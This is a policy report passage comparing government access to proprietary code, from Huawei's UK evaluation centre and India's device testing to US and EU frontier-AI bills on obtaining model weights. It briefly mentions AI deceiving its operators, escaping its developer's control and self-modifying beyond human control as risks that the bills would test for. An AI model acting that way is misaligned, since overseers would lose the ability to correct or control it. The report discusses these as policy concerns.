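In 2019 the inspectors completed 42 evaluations of individual products and four of whole networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering, including default passwords, weak cryptography and programming errors that could let an attacker crash equipment. One set of flaws was so bad that phone companies had to take what the board called extraordinary action. In fixing those flaws, Huawei introduced another major one, and the NCSC then told it to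 rewrite the code entirely. The defects looked like poor engineering, and the NCSC did not believe they resulted from interference by the Chinese state. Any capable attacker could still exploit them.

For several years nobody could be sure that the source code inspected in Banbury matched the software running in the network. Source code has to be compiled, or translated into the binary file that a machine runs. An inspector can compile the source and check that the result matches the installed file, a test known as binary equivalence. An early report, quoted in Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, set the goal that the centre should be able to show this routinely, but in 2019 it still could not. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* warned that Huawei could in principle submit a clean version for review and install one with a backdoor.

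By the 2020 report the centre had confirmed a match for eight product builds. The NCSC was still unimpressed, because each match was a "bespoke project" rather than a result of Huawei's ordinary process. Huawei also kept many versions of the same product. The centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for Britain's four operators. It had no evidence that other countries used any of them, so it could not rely on work done abroad.

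Huawei cooperated, though slowly. It took 18 months to start replacing an operating system that was going out of support, and by the end of 2019 it and the phone companies had dealt with 17 percent of the affected circuit boards. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) later recorded that only a quarter of the circuit boards remained, and that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020. Yet the Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering that year.

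The centre stayed reasonably independent, with some weaknesses. The auditors found that Huawei was late in filling six of nine hardware requests in 2020, and that the letter delegating authority to the centre's director had lapsed for a time. The board also complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. Because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, American sanctions on Huawei also applied to the inspectors and delayed some of their tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company to escape the sanctions.

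In July 2020 the British government announced that Huawei would be removed from the country's 5G networks by 2027, despite the inspection of its code. The United States had tightened its sanctions in May, which forced Huawei to redesign products around different components, and the NCSC doubted that it could provide sufficient assurance about some of the redesigned equipment. Nobody had found a deliberate back door. According to the oversight board, the inspectors had learned enough to manage the equipment already installed. The board still offered only "limited assurance", and said it could do so only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood.

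### Trading algorithms and Regulation AT

The American attempt to gain access to trading firms' source code never led to an inspection. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost and recovered 1,000 points within 20 minutes. Afterwards the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, wanted more insight into automated trading. *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (Crowell Trade Secrets Trends, 2016) explained that the CFTC could get a firm's source code only by subpoena, which the firm could challenge before a federal judge.

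In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required firms to keep their source code, with copies of every change, in a repository available to the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena. The law firm Crow & Cushing thought this unwise, and the trading industry objected strongly. Source code is usually a trading firm's most valuable secret. The code would have stayed on the firm's own computers until officials asked for it, so the dispute was mostly about who could get access to the repository and on whose authority.

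In November 2016 the CFTC made a partial concession in a supplement, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), which would have required the commissioners to vote before staff could obtain code. The commissioners could still have authorised a demand without a subpoena. The revision therefore moved the decision higher up the agency but did not put it before a judge, and critics were not satisfied.

In June 2020, under a new majority, the commission voted three to two to withdraw the whole proposal. The CFTC's notice, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020), rejected any requirement that firms divulge source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the old plan a "likely unconstitutional" overreach, as quoted in FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal*. The FIA is the futures industry's trade association and not a neutral source, but even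 one of the dissenters, Dan Berkovitz, conceded that parts of the proposal were problematic, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. The commission instead proposed broad principles for managing trading risks, with no duty to produce code.

No official read any code under Regulation AT, so it is evidence only about politics and procedure. It is doubtful that reading the code would have helped. Trading programs react to prices, which depend on what everyone else's programs are doing, so a crash can result from many programs that each look sensible. The repository's change history would probably have been most useful after a crash, to establish what a firm was running on a given day. Officials can also get that information by subpoena if the firm has kept the records.

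### Security reviews in China and Russia

China and Russia have mainly asked for code as a condition of selling to sensitive customers. In 2003, Microsoft agreed to let both governments inspect Windows source code under controlled conditions. China went further in late 2014 with rules that would have required its banks' technology suppliers to hand over source code, but suspended them in 2015 after foreign companies and the American government protested. IBM, meanwhile, began letting Chinese officials view some of its code in a secure room. Apple declined China's requests for source code between 2014 and 2016, according to the Reuters investigation *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul* (The Star, 2026), and American law enforcement agencies have also tried and failed to get Apple's code.

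Russia's reviews became much more frequent after its relations with the West broke down in 2014. Reuters reported in 2017 that one Russian agency had carried out 28 reviews of Western products in three years, compared with 13 between 1996 and 2013. Companies including Cisco, SAP and IBM agreed to reviews, which typically took place in "clean rooms" where the inspectors could read the code but not copy or change it. Symantec, a security company, stopped cooperating because it thought one of the testing laboratories was too close to the Russian state.

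The clean rooms kept inspectors from copying code, but an inspector who finds a flaw can still remember it. Reuters also found that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a Russian contractor review ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its own networks. The company said the review took place at its own site outside Russia and that no code left the premises. There is no public evidence that Russia used anything it learned. Congress nonetheless passed a law in 2018 requiring the Pentagon's suppliers to disclose such foreign reviews. Demands for such reviews also help explain why some trade agreements now restrict governments from asking for source code.

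China and Russia have published little about what their inspectors found, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews made anyone safer. A government would ask for the same access whether it wanted to fix faults or exploit them.

### India's cameras and smartphones

Since April 2025, India has required every new internet-connected security camera, whether made there or imported, to pass tests in government laboratories, mainly because of worries about Chinese spying. Makers generally run software tools on their own source code and submit the reports. The laboratories can ask for the code itself if a camera uses the company's own communication protocol instead of a standard one such as Wi-Fi, according to *India's alarm over Chinese spying rocks the surveillance industry* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by Aaj News.

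That is a fairly narrow demand, but testing capacity was a serious problem. The testing agency's 15 laboratories could handle 28 applications at once, and by late May 2025, 342 were pending. The laboratories had finished testing 35 of these, only one of them from a foreign company. One manufacturer complained about having to retest a camera after every software update, and a Delhi shopkeeper said his sales had halved.

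The rules have changed the market, whatever their effect on security. *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies such as Hikvision and Dahua have been unable to sell connected cameras in India since April 1, 2026. Before the change, The News Minute's *Explained* had described a conditional ban, which would apply unless the companies met the certification requirements. Krishnan argues that besides addressing security, the policy favours Indian manufacturers, which held 80 percent of the market by 2025. A rule that requires companies to submit code for testing can therefore act as a trade barrier even if the laboratories never inspect the code.

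In January 2026 Reuters reported that India was considering making 83 smartphone security standards legally binding. Phone makers would carry out a complete security assessment, and Indian laboratories could then check their claims by reviewing source code. Makers would also have to notify a government centre before releasing major updates. In a confidential document that Reuters saw, the industry body MAIT, whose members include Apple and Samsung, called source code review "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy. Business Recorder reported that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, also rejected the idea.

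The government denied the story within a day. Press Information Bureau's *MeitY is conducting routine stakeholder consultations on safety and security requirements* (2026), a statement for the IT ministry, said the ministry "refutes" the claim that it proposed to force companies to share source code, and called its talks with industry routine. According to The Week's *No mandate from govt on source code sharing says MAIT* (2026), MAIT itself said three days later that the ministry had not mandated source code sharing. It pointed to an official memorandum of June 18, 2025, that, MAIT said, overruled any earlier reading.

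*No demand for source code, say phone makers* (2026) largely reconciles the two accounts. The original standard, issued in 2023 and never enforced, provided for laboratories to review source code. The 2025 memorandum replaced that requirement with an internal test report, which leaves out intellectual property but must count the weaknesses found and classify them by risk. Reuters appears to have relied on the unamended text. Some of the industry's own documents appear to have done the same, which suggests that the companies were still opposing a requirement the government had already dropped.

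Phones were exempt from the certification scheme in January 2026 while the IT ministry, which had taken over from the telecom department, worked out which standards were practical. The wider scheme is still growing. In December 2026 the telecom department sought comments on security standards for gateways that connect household and industrial devices to the internet (Kumar, 2026, *Centre seeks industry feedback on draft IoT gateway security norms*). India could revive the demand for phone code, but in its current text it asks companies to report on their own testing.

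### What made access work

| Case | Where the code was | Match with the product in use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada slot machines | Regulator or approved laboratory | Inspectors can check on the casino floor | Still running; one notorious insider fraud |
| North Carolina voting machines | Escrow, open to officials and party chairs | Never reached in the dispute | Two of three vendors left |
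| Huawei in Britain | Secure centre owned by Huawei | Eight builds, after years of effort | Many defects found; Huawei excluded from 5G |
| Regulation AT | Trading firms' own repositories | Never tried | Withdrawn in 2020 |
| Russian reviews | Usually the company's clean room | Little public information | Some firms cooperated, others refused |
| Indian cameras | Makers' reports, code on request | Retesting after updates | In force, with long queues at first |
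| Indian smartphones | Laboratories, in the 2023 draft | Never tried | Code review dropped in 2025 |

Access seems to work where the product is small, changes rarely and can be compared with the version in use. Nevada fits that description best and has the most durable system. Huawei's equipment ran an enormous amount of code in many versions, and for years inspectors could not match the code they inspected to the equipment in use. They never offered more than limited assurance. The queue for camera inspections in India also fits the pattern, since even a simple product is hard to inspect when it comes in thousands of models that keep changing.

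The pattern is real, but it rests on little evidence. Regulation AT and the Indian phone proposal failed before anyone read any code, so they cannot show that reading changeable code is useless. Nevada has other advantages. It controls entry to a profitable market, and it has a numerical standard for much of what it checks, such as the 75 percent minimum that every machine must meet. There was no equivalent figure for the security of a phone network, and that lack may have mattered as much as the size of the code.

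Access to Huawei's code was very productive. A team of about 40 found serious faults in a huge and badly organised body of code and got many of them fixed, but could not promise that no serious faults remained. The size of a body of code and constant changes to it seem to hinder that kind of assurance much more than they hinder the search for faults. A government should decide which of the two it wants before it asks for anybody's code.

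AI models share some of these features. A set of weights is a fixed file, so a custodian can use its hash to check that the deployed model matches the deposited copy. Huawei's inspectors at the Banbury centre took years to get close to a comparable check for compiled software. A well-designed scheme for AI could do better here, at least if the computers serving the model report the hash accurately.

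In other respects AI is as hard to inspect as Huawei's equipment, or harder. An inspector can read a slot machine's program and work out its odds, but has to run an AI model to learn how it behaves. The model's behaviour depends on what users type and which tools it can reach, much as a trading program's depends on the market. The British centre aimed to examine each relevant product at least every two years, but few frontier models stay current for that long.

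AI escrow would also face North Carolina's problem with third-party code such as Windows, but on a larger scale, because a deposit would include other people's training data as well as their code. A law that demanded everything relevant to a model's operation would invite a lawsuit like Diebold's. There is also no agreed measure of safety for language models yet that is comparable to the payout percentage for slot machines.

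Leverage may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Nevada, Britain and India could all make access to code a condition of selling to their customers, but Apple's refusal in China shows that a company with a desirable product can sometimes decline and keep selling. A country that hosts no frontier developer would also be bargaining mainly with access to its market, and would risk the developer switching off its service there. A country that does host one can rely on courts and statutes, although the CFTC had both and still abandoned its attempt.

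## Laws and bills that would give governments AI code and weights

No U.S. statute yet requires AI developers to routinely give their models to the government. The closest proposal is the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025. European Union law already lets officials demand source code in some cases, while the Trump administration relies on a voluntary scheme and considerable pressure.

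### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would take

The bill would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control, use as weapons and deception of their operators. Section 4 would require developers to take part and to give the secretary of energy, on request, whatever materials are necessary for the programme. These may include:

- the system's underlying code
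- the data used to train it
- its weights "or other adjustable parameters"
- its "interface engine or other implementation"
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

The list names weights explicitly, so nobody would have to argue about whether they count as source code. "Interface engine" is much less clear, because the bill doesn't define it and it isn't a standard term in the field. It probably means the software that connects the model to its users, which would include the prompts and filters that a deposit of weights alone would leave out.

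The duty applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A trillion-weight model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so a trillion-weight model of that kind could fall well below it. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

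The bill also defines "developer" broadly, to include anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use. A company that retrained somebody else's very large open-weight model might therefore also have to comply.

A developer that was not complying could not deploy its system. Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access to the system, including by publishing the weights. This is weaker than release approval, because a developer that handed over everything could release a model even if it had done badly in every test. The department would give the developer a report and recommend containment measures, but the bill gives it no power to stop the release.

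Violations would cost at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The minimum comes to $365 million a year, which a company with tens of billions in revenue might pay to keep its secrets. The bill doesn't specify who would decide on a larger fine. It also has no procedure for a developer to contest a request it considers unnecessary.

### A deposit without escrow terms

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would produce something like a deposit, but it lacks most of the features of escrow. There would be no neutral party, because the Department of Energy would be both custodian and beneficiary. There would also be no release condition, so the department could open the material as soon as it arrived. Developers would have no automatic duty to send a new copy when a model changes. The secretary could keep asking for updates, but the department would need some way of knowing when a model had changed.

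More significantly, the bill has no rules on where the department would store the weights after receiving them, who could handle them, how it would protect them from theft or when it would delete them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill does not require the department to return or destroy the files.

The bill has no trade secret clause and provides no payment for developers. General federal law on secrecy and on taking private property would still give developers some protection. But a commercial escrow contract for a payroll program has more detailed custody rules than this bill, which covers some of the most valuable files in the world.

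A defender of the bill could argue that the Department of Energy knows how to store dangerous information because it looks after nuclear weapons secrets. The bill calls for classified testing, which would bring some security rules. But it also calls for independent outside assessments "to the extent feasible" and has no rule on whether those assessors could receive the weights. The department could write such rules itself, but developers would have to accept the handover before knowing what they were.

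The department may request only material necessary to the testing programme, but no clause in the bill limits how it may use that material afterwards. A court might well infer a limit from the bill's stated purposes, which are to inform Congress and support oversight. An explicit ban on the department running the model for its own work would be more reliable.

The bill would require the programme to develop options for government oversight, including "potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. It defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The department would only send proposals to Congress, which would need to pass another law to carry them out, so the clause itself would give the government no power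 to nationalise anything. Even so, a developer might reasonably be wary of giving a complete copy of its model to a programme that would also be studying how to take over the industry.

### Support, objections and progress in Congress

One supporter is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) argues that the government needs to understand the most advanced systems before it can decide how to regulate them. MIRI welcomes the bill's focus on catastrophic dangers and its requirement that the department deliver a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days. MIRI also values the precedent of placing even small burdens on AI development when necessary.

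MIRI describes the bill as making developers disclose "essentially all information" about a system before deploying it. This slightly overstates the text, because developers must provide materials only when the secretary asks. A developer that had joined the programme and received no request would be free to deploy. The bill's effect would therefore depend on how often the department requested materials and whether it had the staff to examine them.

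The same article criticises the bill for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. This is a serious gap, since a dangerous model could be stolen, or could escape its developer's control, before any customer saw it. The bill may cover more than this criticism suggests, because its definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run, which might let the secretary request disclosure early. However, it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with enough computation, so a developer could argue that it had nothing to disclose until training passed the threshold. After that, the secretary could probably request an unreleased model, but no rule requires the company to report that the model exists.

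Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured lighter rules. He urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He was not endorsing S. 2938, and his proposals would not require developers to give anyone their weights.

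The trading industry's objections to Regulation AT, which the CFTC dropped in 2020, apply more strongly to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Regulation AT would have left the code on the firms' own computers until officials asked for it. The bill would let a cabinet secretary demand a complete model without a subpoena, and the department could keep it.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted federal AI rules mainly to prevent a patchwork of state laws. It has made little visible progress. A year later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed a Hawley safety bill, presumably this one, among three AI measures with no timetable for a vote. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

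### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives officials two routes to source code. One, in Article 74, covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce product rules, can inspect the documentation and the data used to train and test such a system, remotely if appropriate. They can get the source code by making a reasoned request, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies with the Act's requirements, and only after they have exhausted the tests and checks they can do with the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

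Article 74 thus makes source code a last resort, which is nearly the reverse of the Hawley-Blumenthal approach. It may also not cover the weights. The Act doesn't define source code, and elsewhere it uses different words for a trained model. An annex lets the certification bodies that assess some high-risk systems examine "the training and trained models", including their relevant parameters, when other methods have failed. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed similar wording for the public authorities, but the final Article 74 refers to source code. A developer could fairly argue that the legislators would have mentioned parameters in Article 74 if they had meant to include them.

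Article 92 is more relevant to frontier developers. It lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer has not supplied enough information to judge compliance. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access through an API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording probably covers weights, whether the Commission receives a copy or inspects them on the developer's machines.

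The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for an Article 92 request, set a deadline and specify the fines for refusal. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation on the Commission's behalf, which would help an office short of specialists but would also increase the number of people with access.

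A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The minimum fine in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have to accrue for more than a year and a half to reach that amount.

Article 78 supplies many of the rules missing from the American bill. Officials and outside experts must protect trade secrets, explicitly including source code. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete material once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The duty to delete would make it hard to turn these powers into a permanent escrow scheme, which would need to keep old versions in case of later accidents. The Act sets no security standard specifically for model weights, and "adequate" leaves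 much to each authority's judgment.

Neither route has had much time to be tested. The European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models only from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply on the same date, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. Such a delay would give national authorities little reason to request source code under Article 74 until those rules apply.

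### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 takes a voluntary approach. It focuses mainly on cybersecurity, since a model that finds flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

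Under the scheme described in the Federal Register, a developer could ask the government whether an unfinished model was likely to be covered. It could work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. It could also give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's release to those partners, so the government could see a model well before the public did.

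The order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against misuse by insiders, limits on use, and protection of intellectual property. As written, these safeguards are better than those in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. But a general clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need to rely on a contract or another law.

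The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies several weaknesses in a voluntary scheme. Major developers might decline to join, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. According to the briefing, collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could also attract attackers, and participating developers might face more probing questions about their architecture, training data and test results.

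The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who could see the framework, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter in Europe, where the AI Office might lawfully ask a developer for a model that the US government wanted to keep to itself.

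### How the export controls changed the bargain

The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models came ten days after the order. Such controls restrict the supply of technology to foreigners. The provider of a service open to anyone online can't easily tell which users are foreign, which may be why the controls ended public access altogether.

Critics think this made the voluntary scheme hard to refuse. The Center for American Progress describes the controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. It points to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI gave a limited launch two weeks later instead of the open launch it had planned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news".

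The think tank also stresses the administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic. Since February 2026, the Defense Department had been fighting the company over a contract for classified work and trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Whatever the official reason for the June controls, other developers could have concluded that disagreeing with the government had serious consequences.

OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request, just after a competitor lost access to its market. But the voluntary framework didn't exist on June 12, so the controls cannot have punished Anthropic for refusing to join it. They may have been a response to the models' real hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Adam Conner, a vice president at the think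 tank, wrote both its analysis and the October article about the unpublished framework, so the two pieces don't come from independent critics.

Still, a developer can take a threat seriously without proof of it. Losing a flagship product for nineteen days, as Anthropic did with Fable, could easily cost more than a statutory fine of $1 million a day. The developer also has no clear way to know what would satisfy the government while the rules are secret.

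A government that helps choose which trusted partners see a model first can reward its allies without holding a copy itself. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which an administration secretly gives early access to one political party's national committee and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. The think tank wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

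### Whether agencies receive weights

Public evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that American agencies mostly use models without receiving the weights. The executive order provides only for "access". Officials can run a cybersecurity benchmark through an API if the developer turns off the filters that would refuse the test questions. The promise of protection against insider misuse would make sense whether officials held sensitive files or could only send prompts, because an employee could misuse an unrestricted hacking model without copying it.

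In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements set up a framework for NIST to receive access to major new models before and after release. They did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public reporting of the results.

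Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government testers in the United States and Britain several versions of its systems, ranging from models with no safeguards to models with full safeguards. This is considerably more access than ordinary customers get, and it lets testers see what a model can do when no safeguards make it refuse. It doesn't require the company to hand over the weights.

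National security agencies may want to use advanced models as well as test them. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing them to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Agencies could do this by buying a secure service, but some classified networks are cut off from the internet, and a model used there has to run on computers inside the network. The weights may then sit on government-controlled hardware under a supply contract, even if no oversight law required their delivery. Separately, the government might be able to compel supply under emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act.

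### Three newer proposals

By December 2026 Congress had three more detailed proposals for frontier AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in who would examine the models, and none appears to depend on a department collecting the weights.

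The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed access rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) led that version, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes both the original training run and later substantial modifications, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

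Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own published safety plans. A company counts as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would have access to all the materials, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the job. But the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking, copying and removal of material.

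Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an ongoing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would judge whether a company's safety plan was good enough, while the annual auditor would check only whether the company followed it. The assessment would cover models that a company uses internally, which would partly close the gap that MIRI found in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

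Security restrictions on these verifiers would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored". The verifiers would report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to describe any important limit on what they could see. This disclosure requirement gives developers a reason not to be too restrictive, since the regulator would learn about it.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the government would receive reports but have no general right to the weights behind them. Developers that violate the audit and transparency rules could be fined up to $1 million a day, which is the minimum fine in S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The House text would require developers to protect unpublished weights and report unauthorised access to them within 72 hours, while S. 2938 would require developers to send the government a copy.

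Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version still relies on independent verification organisations, sets no binding federal safety standards, and is the least prescriptive of the three proposals.

The SAFE AI Act would bring government staff closest to the models. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

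Placing evaluators inside companies could give the government good access without creating another copy of the weights. This arrangement's value would depend on whether evaluators could examine the weights and internal computations or only run tests that the company set up. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. That power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months, long enough for today's frontier models to become obsolete.

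Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have independent verification organisations do the testing. Hashim and colleagues consider it in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A developer that refused the verifiers access would presumably struggle to get approval, which may be a stronger incentive to cooperate than any daily fine.

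The White House is also moving towards outside inspection. Its "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The administration and the newer proposals therefore both prefer to have outsiders inspect models on the developers' premises, whereas the 2025 Senate bill would give the government the models themselves.

| Measure | Material | Who would hold it | Trigger | Penalty or pressure | Safeguards |
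|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Code, data, weights, interface, training details | Energy Department | Secretary's request | At least $1 million a day; no deployment | Classified testing; no custody rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | Source code of high-risk systems | Developer or national authority | Reasoned request after other checks fail | Fines under national rules | Confidentiality, security, deletion |
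| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Model access, including source code | Developer or Commission | Insufficient information or serious risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Reasons and deadline; confidentiality, security, deletion |
| Executive Order 14409 | "Access"; weights not specified | Not public | Developer volunteers | None in the order; export controls as possible pressure | Confidentiality and limits on use, in unpublished terms |
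| NIST testing agreements | Use of new models before and after release | Apparently the developer | Agreement with each company | None known | Set by agreement |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Materials, systems and staff | Developer | Annual audit; ongoing assessment of the largest firms | Up to $1 million a day for audit violations | On-site review and copying limits for audits |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Models tested inside the company | Developer | Before internal use or release | Civil penalties; power to block release | Evaluators work inside the company |
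| MONITOR Act | Models tested by independent bodies | Apparently the developer | Before release | No release without approval | Private verifiers do the testing |

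## How compulsory licensing works and how much of an AI system it reaches

The newer American bills would let outsiders examine a model and perhaps block its release, but none appears to let an agency run the model for its own work or let a rival company sell it. A compulsory licence could grant such rights. The rules for these licences come mainly from patent law, and governments have used them mostly for medicines, so they fit AI rather awkwardly.

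### The steps under international patent rules

Most countries work within TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Its Article 31, reproduced in IPPT's *Article 31*, sets the conditions for using a patent without the owner's consent. It doesn't list permitted grounds, so each country chooses its own, such as an epidemic, an abusive price or a failure to supply the market.

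Suppose a health ministry wants to use a patented technique that makes large models cheaper to run in public hospitals, and the patent's owner refuses. The ministry's request would go through roughly these steps:

1. The authority considers the request on its own merits. A blanket licence over all AI patents would be hard to defend.
2. The ministry shows that it spent a reasonable time seeking a licence on reasonable commercial terms. The country may waive this step in a national emergency, in other cases of extreme urgency, or for public non-commercial use. Public hospitals would probably qualify without any emergency, though the ministry would still have to inform the owner.
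3. The authority limits the licence's scope and duration to its purpose. The owner keeps the patent and can go on licensing it to others, and the ministry must use the licence mainly to supply the domestic market.
4. The ministry pays adequate remuneration, which takes into account the economic value of the licence.
5. A court or another independent higher authority can review both the decision and the payment.
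6. The licence becomes liable to end once the circumstances behind it have gone and are unlikely to return.

If a court or competition authority has found that the owner acted anticompetitively, a government can skip the negotiation and ignore the domestic-market limit. The rules are stricter for semiconductor patents, which governments may license only for public non-commercial use or to correct anticompetitive conduct. A country therefore could not license a foreign chip designer's patents to a local commercial rival without such a finding.

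*On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets to Safeguard Public Health* (Gurgula and McDonagh, 2025) reports that developing countries have granted most of the compulsory patent licences issued since TRIPS took effect in 1995. These licences mainly covered conventional drugs for diseases such as HIV and hepatitis C, which a competent manufacturer can copy using the patent or the pill itself.

The hospital licence would be less useful. The ministry's engineers could use the patented technique, but they would have to write the software themselves. Article 31 covers only patents, so the ministry would have no right to the owner's copyrighted code and would not receive the owner's weights.

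Patents on AI techniques are also seldom the obstacle for a government. Google has held a US patent on the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, since 2019. Its competitors built their businesses on transformers anyway, and Google is not known to have sued any of them over the patent. Patents may become more of an obstacle as the industry matures. *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS, describes what appears to be the first patent pool for such models, in which companies license their patents to one another. A pool with published terms would also make compulsory licences harder to justify, since an applicant could usually accept those terms instead.

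### Government use in the United States

Under section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, a federal agency can start using a patented invention before compensating the owner. The agency doesn't need an emergency, an application or a prior offer. The owner can sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation" but can't get an order stopping the use.

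Contractors have the same protection if they act for the government with its authorisation or consent. Congress added this in 1918 to relieve the contractor "entirely from liability of every kind" for patent infringement in government work, according to a Supreme Court passage in *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US* by KEI, a nonprofit that campaigns for access to medicines. Such authorisations are fairly routine. Gurgula and McDonagh cite a KEI review that found them in 59 of 62 federal COVID-19 contracts.

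Section 1498 also covers copyright, so it reaches further into an AI system than Article 31 does. An agency that had a developer's source code could run it, and the developer could claim only money. The same would apply to other copyright holders. If a court decided that a set of weights contained copies of novels, the novelists could seek compensation from the United States but could not stop the agency from running the model. The section covers protected chip layouts too.

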